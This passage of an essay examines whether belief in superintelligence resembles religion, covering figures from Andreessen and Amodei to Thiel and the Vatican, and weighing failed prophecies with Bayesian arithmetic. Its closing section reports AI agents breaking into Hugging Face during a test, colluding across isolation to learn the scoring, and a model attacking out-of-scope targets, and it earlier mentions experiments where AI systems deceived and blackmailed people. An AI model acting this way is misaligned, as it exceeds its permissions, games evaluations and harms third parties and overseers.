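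His charge of negligence doesn't depend on superintelligence being a fairy tale, because people who fear superintelligence would agree that such a test was reckless. In a comment on an earlier post, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, a safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models objected to his conclusion. The researcher argued that if these models cannot become superintelligent, others will look for a method that can produce superintelligence, and people should discuss the danger before that method is found.

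Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026) objects to the race on democratic grounds. It says that the public would probably vote to stop it, but that the companies belong to people who expect to build a "Machine God". It cites a Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Concern about AI does not necessarily mean support for a ban. Still, people can ask why the executives should decide this for everyone else without settling whether those executives are religious.

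Avital Balwit, who works in the AI industry, answers the charge in *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (2026). She writes that people at San Francisco parties joke about "building God", but nobody she has met means it literally. They want a word for a machine that might one day know or do almost anything. Most are materialists with no religion, and she doubts that they are trying to replace one. She says they have full and interesting lives, and their work happens to raise old questions about what people are and what comes after them. She concedes that their community has ended up with "many of the working parts of a faith".

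Balwit works for a leading AI company, so she knows these people well and has reason to think kindly of them. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) quotes a different account from a book by the journalist Karen Hao, in which an OpenAI researcher describes colleagues who believe that AGI will cause "literally, a rapture."

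## The comparison in companies, politics and churches, 2023 to 2026

Balwit is chief of staff to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has warned other people in the industry against talking like prophets. Investors, officials and clergy also use religious language about AI. Some use it to dismiss their opponents, others to correct their own side, and a few to state religious beliefs they actually hold. Nearly all of them could gain or lose money or influence depending on what the public believes about AI. That is a reason to check what they say, but it doesn't make them wrong.

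### A cult in California

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *AI Will Save the World*, a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words in which he told people to stop "freaking out" about AI (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*). Andreessen (2023) divided those calling for regulation into Baptists and bootleggers. During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it was good for business. Andreessen's bootleggers were companies that wanted rules to keep out competitors.

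He described many of the Baptists as a cult. California was famous for cults, he wrote, and this one belonged to a long tradition of groups that expect the world to end. He thought its members sounded extreme because they had worked themselves into a frenzy, not because they knew something others did not.

Andreessen also argued that AI is mathematics and code, so it is not alive and cannot want to kill anyone. But a chess program is not alive either, and it still plays to win. His stronger objection was to ask what test could prove the believers wrong. Since then, researchers have watched AI systems deceive and blackmail people in experiments. Those results count against the view that a program could never do such things, but they don't show that one will kill everybody.

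His firm invests in AI companies that strict rules could slow down, so he had a financial interest in the debate. The charge he made could also be made against him. That October he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which many sentences begin "We believe". He ends it with a list of "patron saints", and he calls it a form of murder when people die because the AI that could have saved them was delayed. Gebru and Torres put him in the same TESCREAL bundle as the people he was mocking.

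Some American officials have made similar attacks. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation, though he did not call it a cult. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said in February 2026 that Amodei had a "God-complex". The remark had little bearing on his dispute with Amodei at the time, which was over how the military could use Anthropic's models.

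### Amodei's warnings to his own side

In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what might go right if AI became smarter than Nobel prizewinners in most fields. He began by explaining why he rarely discussed the subject. He disliked hearing the heads of AI companies talk as if each were "a prophet leading their people to salvation", and thought it dangerous to see practical goals "in essentially religious terms". He also wanted to avoid talking about uploaded minds and space travel, because he thought they made the future sound like a fantasy for a small subculture.

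He then tried to be specific about what intelligence can and can't speed up. Cells grow at their own pace, and patients in a trial have to live through the months that the trial lasts. Suppose that a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them spent on thinking and four on waiting for experiments. Machines that think 100 times as fast would cut the total only to

6/100 + 4 = 4.06 years,

which is about two and a half times as fast. Amodei expected AI to find ways around some of these delays, so his forecast was still spectacular. He thought AI might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten, and perhaps double the human lifespan. Unlike most visions of paradise, this one comes with reasons that a biologist can dispute and a date by which it could prove wrong.

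The essay's title, which is less restrained than its opening, comes from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan in which people return to nature while machines watch over them.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei applied the same rule to fear. He asked people to avoid "doomerism", which he defined as the belief that disaster is inevitable and, more broadly, as "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He thought some of the least sensible voices had become the loudest in 2023 and 2024, and that they had caused a backlash by sounding like preachers or science-fiction writers and calling for extreme measures without enough evidence. In a footnote, he rejected prophecies of both salvation and doom because he thought neither helps anyone deal with the real world.

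Amodei's case against inevitable doom is technical. Many pessimists expect a machine trained on many different tasks to learn to seek power. He replied that this assumes a machine with one narrow goal, whereas language models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text. He still thought some of those characters could be dangerous. A model might conclude from reading about morality that humans deserve to die for eating animals, or decide that it was in a video game and had to defeat all the other players.

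The label "doomerism" fits some of his opponents badly. Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop superintelligence, does not think doom is inevitable. Amodei, by contrast, called stopping the technology "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. Anyone who held both Yudkowsky's view of the danger and Amodei's view that stopping it is untenable would have to expect doom.

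In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi complained that Amodei was trying to look like the sensible middle while attacking people who speak too plainly. Amodei used dramatic language himself, calling AI a "rite of passage" and a test whose result would depend on "our spirit and our soul".

The New Republic dismissed such phrases, and similar ones from Sam Altman of OpenAI, as "religious bromides". It compared the two men to oil executives, who also want regulations that protect their future earnings. Amodei does have that interest, and he also gains if people believe that nobody can stop AI but that careful companies can build it safely. These interests don't determine whether his reply about humanlike characters is correct, but researchers can at least investigate that.

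### Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, once gave money to Yudkowsky's institute. He now seems to fear the institute's proposed remedy more than the AI it warns about. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition gains great power before Christ returns. Journalists obtained recordings. Thiel expected the Antichrist to win power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from one of Paul's letters. He said the Antichrist might have been a mad scientist in earlier centuries but would now be someone who wanted to stop science, and he gave the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples.

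Thiel is a Christian, so he may mean this literally, but it also works as an attack on his opponents. He doesn't expect AI to save anyone. In June 2025 he told the columnist Ross Douthat that its effects might be comparable to the internet's. He also called transhumanism too modest compared with Christianity, because it would change people's bodies but not their souls.

Part of his argument does not depend on the Antichrist. An authority strong enough to stop every dangerous AI project could be very hard to remove, which is the danger Bostrom saw in a bad singleton. But governments have limited nuclear weapons by treaty without creating a world dictator, and a ban on the largest AI systems might not need one either. Thiel also has a commercial interest in the subject, since Palantir sells AI software to armies and governments. Douthat asked whether such surveillance technology might be what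 an Antichrist would need. Thiel said he did not think that was what he was doing.

### Idols and the Tower of Babel

The Catholic Church thinks people are wrong to hope for salvation from AI. In January 2025 two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a document on AI and human intelligence. According to The Boston Pilot's *Old and new*, it teaches that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think, and that people should treat it as a tool. The document calls it idolatry to put a human creation in God's place. It warns that AI may be more seductive than the idols in the Bible, which had mouths but could not speak, and that people who worshipped AI would really be worshipping humanity.

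Leo XIV, elected that May, took his name partly from Leo XIII, who wrote about the industrial revolution in 1891. In his first encyclical, or formal teaching letter, *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) offered a choice between a new Tower of Babel and a city where God and humanity live together. The Boston Pilot's *Magnifica Humanitas* quotes his warning against "building a future that excludes God" and against pretending that data can capture "the mystery of the person". A Catholic who accepts this would find it hard to regard uploading a mind as resurrection.

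The encyclical also asks much less of people than Bostrom did in *Astronomical Waste*. It borrows a speech from *The Lord of the Rings*, in which Gandalf says that people don't have to master all the tides of the world, but should fight the evil in their own time and leave clean earth for those who come after. Someone who took this advice would still care about later generations, but would not try to calculate the value of 10³⁸ minds.

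The Church has its own interest in the debate over AI, because it teaches a rival account of salvation and Leo called the digital world "a new continent to be evangelized". But his practical demands don't require belief in God. NHPR's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026) reports that he wants states to regulate AI companies more strictly and to "disarm" AI, which includes ending both the commercial and the military race. He thinks going more slowly could be a way of caring for people.

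Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, helped present the encyclical. He said that commercial pressure, geopolitics and pride can all conflict with doing the right thing, and asked religious communities to push AI in a better direction. According to The Indian Express' *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them*, the company had already held months of private meetings with dozens of scholars of different faiths, many of whom had to sign confidentiality agreements. Olah wanted them to help teach Claude, Anthropic's AI, to behave morally, and to discuss whether such systems might be conscious. One guest, Rabbi Mois Navon, came away thinking that his hosts regarded Claude as a being with moral rights.

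Having rights does not make a being a god, and people can ask a rabbi about ethics without expecting a machine to save them. Leo's encyclical raises a different objection, that a "more moral AI" is not enough if only a few people decide what its morality should be. Consulting many faiths helps, but Anthropic still chose whom to invite and decides which advice to follow.

### A church with a tax exemption

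The engineer Anthony Levandowski went further than any of these people and founded a church for AI, called Way of the Future. Lynn, in *They Are Building a Church for an AI God*, dates it to 2015, when Levandowski was a central figure in Google's self-driving car project. The US tax authorities recognised the church as a religious charity. Its stated purpose was "the realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence".

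Levandowski told *Wired* in 2017 that a machine a billion times smarter than the smartest human would effectively be a god, though not one that makes lightning. He hoped it would treat people as respected elders, and thought that even living as a pet would be better than living as livestock. He did not promise resurrection or endless bliss. But intelligence alone seems a poor reason for worship, since people don't worship the best mathematicians.

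The church also said on its website that machines might want to know who had been friendly to their cause, so it planned to record who had helped and for how long. Roko's AI would have needed such a list. The church did not threaten anyone with torture, but whoever kept the list would be gathering evidence so that an AI that did not yet exist could judge people.

Levandowski had a professional interest in AI, and running the church would have made him a religious leader too. The church never held regular services. He began to close it in 2020 and gave its funds, about $175,000, to a civil rights charity. The closure became public in February 2021, a few weeks after Donald Trump pardoned him for stealing trade secrets from Google. In November 2023 he told Bloomberg that he was reopening the church and that a couple of thousand people wanted to take part.

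The taz article *Wenn Technologie zur Religion wird* describes a "Church of AI" that wants to build an artificial being to support, care for and control its members. The church promises to merge humans and machines "with the aim of religion and the method of science", a motto that the occultist Aleister Crowley used more than a century ago.

Balwit, who works much closer to the most capable systems, looks for God elsewhere. She attends churches and synagogues. Her friends assume she goes for the community, but she says she wants communion with something greater, and looks for it in silence, prayer and singing.

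### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, and said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) counted 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI received.

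Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had once considered how to divide the universe among people who did good, replied that Coxon was correct. He added that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent "within the next decade", as Newport quotes him in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Some reports shortened this to "this decade", which would leave about four years instead of ten. Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

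Many of the replies used religious language. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, called the industry's people "worshippers of machines" and noted that some readers suspected a publicity stunt. Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, divided the staff of AI companies into those who think they are saving humanity from AI and those who think they are saving it through AI. Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, described two incompatible futures, a Silicon Valley utopia and a disaster nobody can comprehend. Rensin (2026), in *We Want AI to Kill Us All*, opened with a parody of the Sermon on the Mount in which Jesus "aligns" his disciples. He thought that AI would probably not kill us but that we want it to, and used Freud's theories of suicide to explain why. Such a wish, even if real, would not be evidence of what AI will do.

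The German newspaper taz had argued that talk of doom is mostly marketing, because it makes the product sound all-powerful. Coxon is a poor example of this, because although he may have gained attention, he gave up a good deal of money. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left after four months, when he needed six to receive any shares. His account is evidence of what his colleagues believe, but not of any particular misconduct. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its rivals, though he was worried about what the pressure to win would make companies do.

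Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that people more senior than Coxon had said much the same since 2023. Public attitudes had changed, partly because many Americans had turned against the data centres that AI companies were building near them. People also find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, whether or not it is true, so 169 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right. Politicians mostly did not mention religion. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

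Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, used the resignation to introduce his interview with Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. The title comes from the philosopher Eric Voegelin, who accused communists and fascists of trying to bring about the last judgment by political means. Gilman thinks AI companies are doing the same with technology, whether they promise plenty or extinction. That may describe an executive who promises both, but Coxon's warning included neither judgment nor paradise, and he suggested that companies might need to pause.

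Kelly was talking about the singularity in general. He found it silly that people expect AI either to make everyone immortal or to kill everyone, with "nothing in between". He rejects both outcomes and calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects life to improve slightly and unevenly, with new problems at every step. He said paradise would bore him because there would be nothing left to do.

His complaint is fair when applied to people who see only two possible futures, but Hubinger and Amodei allow for others. Someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance leaves 90 per cent for all the other possibilities, including Kelly's. Protopia is also a forecast, and sounding moderate does not make it more likely.

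Kelly also argued that people can recognise a singularity only afterwards. Nobody who lived through the invention of language announced that it would change everything. Every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before take-off, so the singularity will always seem to be just ahead. He is right about the curve, but something that grows exponentially can still reach a limit. If bacteria double every minute and fill a bottle at noon, the bottle is less than 1 per cent full at seven minutes to twelve. Earlier false alarms that the bottle was about to fill would give an observer no more reason to ignore the next one.

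Kelly has spent much of his career writing hopefully about technology, which gives him a reason to favor predictions of gradual progress over predictions of catastrophe. He is also religious, and told Gilman about his conversion on an Easter morning in Jerusalem.

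## Does likeness to religion count against a claim about AI?

Most people who call belief in superintelligence a religion mean it as an objection, but they rarely explain why sounding religious would make a claim less likely to be true. They may think that the claim is left over from Christianity, that people have made similar claims for two thousand years and have always been wrong, or that the claim relies on enormous stakes, as Pascal's wager does. A claim about AI can be open to one of these objections and not to the others.

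### Where an idea came from

The German philosopher Karl Löwith (1949) famously argued, in *Meaning in History*, that the modern idea of progress is left over from religion. In his account, the ancient Greeks and Romans saw history as a cycle in which cities and peoples rise and decline as living things do. Jews and Christians replaced the cycle with a single story that runs from the creation to the last judgment. He thought that modern philosophers of progress, such as Condorcet, Hegel and Marx, had kept the shape of this story and taken God out of it. He preferred the ancients, whom he called "more moderate in their speculations" in a passage that McKinnell quotes. If Löwith was right, a critic could treat the singularity as the latest version of this story.

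Another German philosopher, Hans Blumenberg, disagreed. In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (Blumenberg, 1983), first published in German in 1966, he compared Löwith's claim to an accusation that somebody has seized church property. The accuser has to identify the property and show that the Church owned it first and that somebody took it. Blumenberg did not think Löwith had done this for progress. In Christian eschatology, an event breaks into history from outside and ends it, whereas people who believe in progress expect something already happening within history to continue. Also, by the time the idea of progress emerged, Christians mostly dreaded the last day, and Blumenberg could not see how their dread could have turned into confidence about the future.

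He suggested more ordinary sources for the idea. Astronomers had learned that they could measure slow movements in the sky more accurately by comparing observations made centuries apart, so their knowledge kept growing, though no astronomer lived to see much of that. Writers had compared the books of their day with those of Greece and Rome, and some had decided that the ancients could be surpassed.

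Blumenberg could still explain why talk of progress often sounds religious. Christianity had taught people to expect an account of where the whole of history was going. When they stopped believing the Christian account, they still wanted one, and philosophers felt obliged to supply it. To do so, the philosophers stretched the modest observation that people can improve on earlier work into a law that history must improve. Blumenberg called this "reoccupation", because a new idea fills a place in people's thinking that an old one left empty.

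Claims about AI can be modest or overstretched. A researcher who plots what AI systems could do each year and extends the line a little makes a claim that next year's results can refute. Kurzweil turned a similar graph into a law that evolution continues until machines fill the universe. Someone can reject Kurzweil's law and still accept the researcher's graph.

Moynihan applies Blumenberg's idea to AI and finds many old habits of thought in discussions of it. Medieval theologians such as William of Ockham distinguished everything God could do from what he actually does in keeping with the moral and natural order. Moynihan compares this to the distinction between a superintelligence that might do anything and one that its makers have aligned. He also thinks the wish to fill space with minds descends from the religious belief that God had filled the universe with life, because a full universe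 was better than an empty one. Astronomers have found no life beyond Earth, so some people now treat filling the universe as a job for humanity.

Moynihan still thinks the risks of AI are real, and he treats the history as a reason to watch for places where people expect too much of a sensible idea. His main example is the hope that an aligned AI will give a final, perfect answer to how everyone should live. He wants to make the world "survivable rather than solved", because people can keep correcting their values only if nobody has made those values permanent.

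Moynihan also separates apocalypse from extinction. An apocalypse completes a moral order, giving the good and the wicked what they deserve and showing that history had a point. Extinction ends the moral order, because the physical universe continues with nobody in it who cares about right and wrong. This fits the earlier comparison with Christian teaching, in which extinction matched only an end and a duty. But people can still give extinction religious meaning. Moynihan thinks he did so himself at the end of his 2020 book on the subject, where he wrote about intellect eventually triumphing over nature. He sees the same thing in Bertrand Russell's gloom about the death of the universe, since people feel deprived of eternity only if part of them expected it.

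A belief's origin is a reason to doubt it when the belief has no other support and the same origin would have produced it whether or not it was true. If you remember nearly drowning as a child, and then learn that the scene comes from a film you saw at the time, you no longer have good reason to trust the memory. But if your mother finds the hospital records, you can again believe that you nearly drowned, wherever the memory came from.

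In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had begun as a "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle, an atheist, disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. It did resemble Genesis, but the resemblance didn't help physicists decide whether the theory was true. Evidence that did help came in 1965, when two radio astronomers reported a faint glow of microwaves from every part of the sky. The glow made sense if the universe had once been hot and dense, and it was very hard to explain on Hoyle's rival theory.

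People can assess the claim that AI could kill everyone by examining its premises about what programs do. But no observation could confirm that a universe full of minds is better than a nearly empty one, and the main support for this claim is that it seems right to the people who hold it. If they grew up among Christian ideas, it might have seemed right to them even if it were wrong, so its history should make them a little less sure of it, though not drop it altogether. Belief in the equal worth of every person also owes a good deal to Christianity, and few atheists would give it up for that reason.

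The same test applies to the sceptics. When Alan Turing listed objections to thinking machines in 1950, he began with a theological one, that God has given immortal souls to people but not to machines. Someone who feels certain that no program could match a human being may also have inherited that feeling from religion.

### The record of failed prophecies

Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, asked how often claims of this kind come true. He imagined a man who walks up to you and says God is coming to earth, perhaps in 200 years but perhaps in 20. The man says that if people prepare, they will have heaven on earth and their descendants may spread across the galaxy, but if they do not, they will all die, or worse. Briggs thought most arguments for large investments in AI alignment had the same form. Every earlier claim of that form had been wrong, so he gave the new ones a weight very close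 to zero. Surveys of experts in the field would not change his mind much either, since members of any group that expects a god will report that they expect one.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum answered with other comparisons. One asked what Briggs would have told a physicist who warned in 1942 that atomic weapons were coming, or a doctor who warned in January 2020 that a new disease could kill millions. The same reader imagined an Aztec ruler in 1519 whose scouts report strangers in giant boats. Some priests think a god has returned, and the ruler ignores the report because the priests are known to be always wrong.

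The Aztec example is the cleverest, because the religious explanation is false and the danger is real. Many historians think the Spanish or their converts invented the story about the god later, but the example works without it. The atomic example is more mixed. The physicist would have been right about the weapons, but they have not caused human extinction, so the example supports taking warnings about new powers seriously more than it supports any particular forecast of the outcome.

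Another reader imagined that the man at the start of Briggs's post could show that praying to the approaching god gets results, that anyone can learn to do it, that companies have made billions from it, and that the prayers work better every year. The reader argued that it would then be foolish to keep treating him like the others. The reader meant that AI already exists, whereas no earlier prophet could produce even a small part of a god.

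This is a disagreement about how much a bad record should count against new evidence, and Bayes's rule gives a way to work it out. The odds of a claim are its chance of being true divided by its chance of being false. The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Then

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence.

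Suppose that one prophecy in 1,000 comes true, which is generous given the record. The odds are then 1 to 999. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 20 raises them to 20 to 999, a chance of 2 per cent. But if the claim about AI belongs with forecasts of dangerous new technologies, and one in ten of those comes true, the odds start at 1 to 9. The same evidence raises them to 20 to 9, a chance of 69 per cent. The table continues the calculation with further pieces of evidence, each just as strong and independent of the others. All the figures here and in the table are invented.

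| Where AI belongs | Before any evidence | After one piece | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With prophecies | 0.1% | 2.0% | 28.6% | 88.9% |
| With forecasts of dangerous technology | 10% | 69.0% | 97.8% | 99.9% |

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the comparison with religion after one piece of evidence, but after three the two sides almost agree. This happens only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Briggs was therefore right to be wary of surveys, because the answers of a hundred researchers who have all read the same three books are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

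Nobody has to choose a single comparison, either. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that AI belongs with the prophecies, and 10 per cent sure that it belongs with the technologies, should start at

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%.

One piece of evidence with a strength of 20 then raises this person's estimate to 18 per cent, nine times the figure for someone who allowed only for prophecies. To keep his estimate near zero, Briggs would have to be almost certain that he had picked the right comparison, or think the evidence was very weak.

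Comparing AI warnings to religious prophecies is most useful if both fail for the same reason. Prophecies of the last day failed because visions and calculations from scripture contain no information about when the world will end. AI researchers might be wrong for other reasons, such as wanting grants. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by a student of philosophy and religion, finds that AI researchers have a poor record. In 1973 a British report described widespread disappointment among people who had entered the field with high hopes. Japan put $850 million into an AI project that began in 1981 and had achieved little by 1992. Climate scientists have done much better. In one review of 17 climate models from 1970 to 2000, all correctly predicted warming and ten matched the observed rate. The student concludes that people should trust climate scientists' warnings more than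 those of AI researchers.

Climate forecasts probably do deserve more trust than AI forecasts, since climate scientists can test their models against decades of measurements. But AI forecasters don't always overestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future, reported in 2026 that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating it. Neither kind of error shows whether a very capable machine would be dangerous, because someone could be twenty years off about when engineers will build one and still be right about what it would do.

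The student also notices that nobody can look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to do it. Survivors would therefore see an unbroken run of failures whether such predictions were hopeless or fairly good. Philosophers disagree about how far this weakens the record as evidence. The problem doesn't apply to the prediction that Christ would return in 1844, because plenty of people would have been around to see it come true. For judging predictions of extinction, the record of smaller disasters is more helpful, since plagues and conquests leave witnesses. That record contains both false alarms and warnings that people should have heeded.

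Briggs later said he would put his case differently. He still thought messianic claims about AI were very likely wrong, but he now suspected that people from Christian cultures were using familiar images to express their hopes and fears about something new. He did not think this justified complacency. One commenter had argued from the same suspicion that if people like stories about a single godlike being, they may pay too little attention to duller possibilities, such as many ordinary AI systems gradually taking over the economy.

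### When large stakes make an argument suspect

Yudkowsky thought people were too quick to reject an argument because it mentioned a huge prize. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2009), he recalls telling somebody at lunch that if physics allows our species an infinite future, losing that future would outweigh every finite mistake. The other person asked whether this was a form of Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky had often heard the same reply to cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that doctors will one day revive them.

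In his view, these people were reasoning backwards. They saw that the prize was large enough to justify a gamble at very long odds, assumed that the odds must be long, and stopped thinking. Pascal's argument had two faults, neither of which was the size of the prize. The chance that his particular God exists was tiny and had nothing to support it, and other gods, equally unlikely, might give the opposite reward for the same act. An argument with a large prize and decent odds has neither fault.

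This is right about finite prizes, but an infinite prize causes a different problem. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2003) considers someone who tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of an infinite expectation is still infinite, so by Pascal's arithmetic this person does as well as a devout believer. So does anyone who goes out for a beer, since there is some chance that they will end the evening converted. The argument therefore gives no reason to choose faith over going out for a beer, however likely it is that God exists.

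Very large finite prizes can cause a similar problem, as Yudkowsky admitted in the same post. One way to judge a theory before seeing any evidence is to halve its probability for every extra bit of information needed to describe it. Ten extra characters, at eight bits each, make a story about 10²⁴ times less likely. But ten characters are also enough to promise 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ years of bliss, so someone who multiplies the two will always obey whoever tells the most extravagant story. It is therefore reasonable to be suspicious of huge stakes, provided that one then checks the odds. *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, a LessWrong post, makes the related point that any finite version of the wager needs a high enough probability. A person who gives a silly story odds of 1 in 2,000, when the odds should be far lower, can go badly wrong.

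Most people who fear that AI will cause human extinction do not base their case on a tiny probability. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people working on AI safety put the chance of extinction within ten years at 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and sometimes at 99. The writer guesses about 1 per cent, and people regularly plan for dangers that likely.

A commenter replied that the post had addressed the wrong probability. When critics mention Pascal, they mean the small probability of a future with septillions of people, and a high risk of extinction makes that probability even smaller. If humanity had an even chance of dying out in each century, it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of lasting ten centuries.

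Both are right, but about different arguments. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, a project that reduces the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. If a good charity can save a life for $5,000, the project is worth up to $40 million, which is a sensible sum that people can argue about. If we also count Bostrom's 10³⁸ digital minds, and assume only a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that they will ever exist, the project is worth a trillion lives, several times the number of people who have ever lived. Almost all of that value comes from two numbers that nobody can check. Someone who worries about extinction can leave out this second calculation and still have a strong case.

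**Endless torment.** This claim relies more on the size of the stakes. Literally endless torment would need the same undiscovered physics as Yudkowsky's infinite future. He dismissed the danger that somebody might revive a frozen person in a dystopia and not let them die, calling such possibilities "exotic" and much less likely than good ones. He gave no argument for this in the post, and by 2017 he was worried enough about fates worse than death to suggest how designers might avoid them.

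Astronomical suffering could come about through causes that people can study, such as reversed goals and threats between rival machines, so the danger is more than a story with a large number attached. But nobody has data on how often these causes would lead to such suffering, and people who compare many speculative dangers are likely to exaggerate whichever looks worst. Suppose that 100 projects to prevent suffering are each worth 10 units, and that each estimate is typically wrong by 20 in either direction. The project that looks best will seem to be worth about 60. If the estimates were typically wrong by only 1, it would seem to be worth about 12.5. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* uses this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, as a reason to prefer the less speculative option. The effect matters less for precautions as easy as checking a program for sign errors.

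**Personal judgment** comes closest to Pascal's wager. It requires the machine to judge people by one particular rule, and critics of Roko's basilisk pointed out that rival machines with the opposite rule have just as much support. *Where Does Pascal's Wager Fail?* describes the same objection to Pascal. A well-known weakness of the objection is that the chances of two opposite gods or machines will hardly ever be exactly equal, and if the stakes are large enough, even a tiny difference should decide the matter. But people can't use that difference to choose between them if nobody can detect it.

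### What anyone could observe

People can judge a testable claim without relying on how much is at stake or where the idea came from. Once extinction happened, it would be too late to test a prediction of it, so the useful observations are of events that would lead up to it.

| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI could kill everyone | Systems evade control more often as they become more capable | Capable systems keep to their instructions for years, even when nobody could catch them |
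| AI could create paradise | Doctors extend healthy life by decades, or an uploaded animal keeps what it had learned | Biological limits hold, or copies of brains never behave like the originals |
| AI could torment vast numbers of minds | Scientists find good evidence that some programs suffer, or AI systems carry out threats against one another | Scientists find good evidence that programs cannot suffer |
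| AI would judge individuals | Designers build a system to reward or punish people for their past, or a system starts to do so unasked | People learn to read a system's goals and find no interest in anyone's past |

Even these observations can be hard to interpret, because people react to predictions. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the example of a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank by expecting it to fail. He argues that people's expectations about AI may change its future just as much. A warning can also prevent what it predicts. In the Bible, Jonah tells Nineveh that it will fall in forty days, the people repent, and it does not fall. Outside observers couldn't tell whether Jonah had saved the city or made a mistake. Scientists who warned about the ozone layer were in a better position, because they could measure the chemicals and the damage,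 then track the chemicals' decline after governments banned them. Forecasters who want to avoid Jonah's problem need to say in advance what they expect to see along the way.

Measurements of this kind now exist for AI capability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, records how long a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that a system completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A later correction cut the values for recent systems by up to 20 per cent, which is small compared with the overall increase. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours at least, and said that METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. These are mostly software tasks, and a system that fails half the time would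 not do a job well. But this is progress in Blumenberg's modest sense, which people can measure from year to year without a theory of where history is going.

The clearest evidence about control comes from July 2026. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered that its own AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI found out a week after the attack ended. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

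In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published results from tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the institute gave the model a simulated network and switched off some of its safeguards. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3 per cent of runs. This is the pattern in the first row of the table, but two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the safeguards are meant to prevent such attacks.

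How much these results should change anyone's mind depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose that people who think AI will escape control would have given an incident like the one at Hugging Face an 80 per cent chance of happening by now, and people who think it will not would have given it 20 per cent. The incident is then four times as likely on the first view as on the second, and somebody who gave the first view a 10 per cent chance should now give it about 31 per cent. That is a large change, but it concerns loss of control, which could end in many ways short of extinction. The Hugging Face incident, in July, ended with no deaths and a pause in some of OpenAI's training.

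For paradise and hell, the strength of the same evidence is close to 1. Agents would be about as likely to break into a company to find out how a test works whether or not some later machine was going to raise the dead. The results matter only because both pictures require a very powerful machine. Someone who used to give such a machine a 25 per cent chance, and now gives it 50 per cent, should double their estimates of everything that depends on it, so a heaven that had one chance in a million would then have two in a million. Further progress on METR's tasks could at most double that again, because the chance of the machine cannot rise above 100 per cent.

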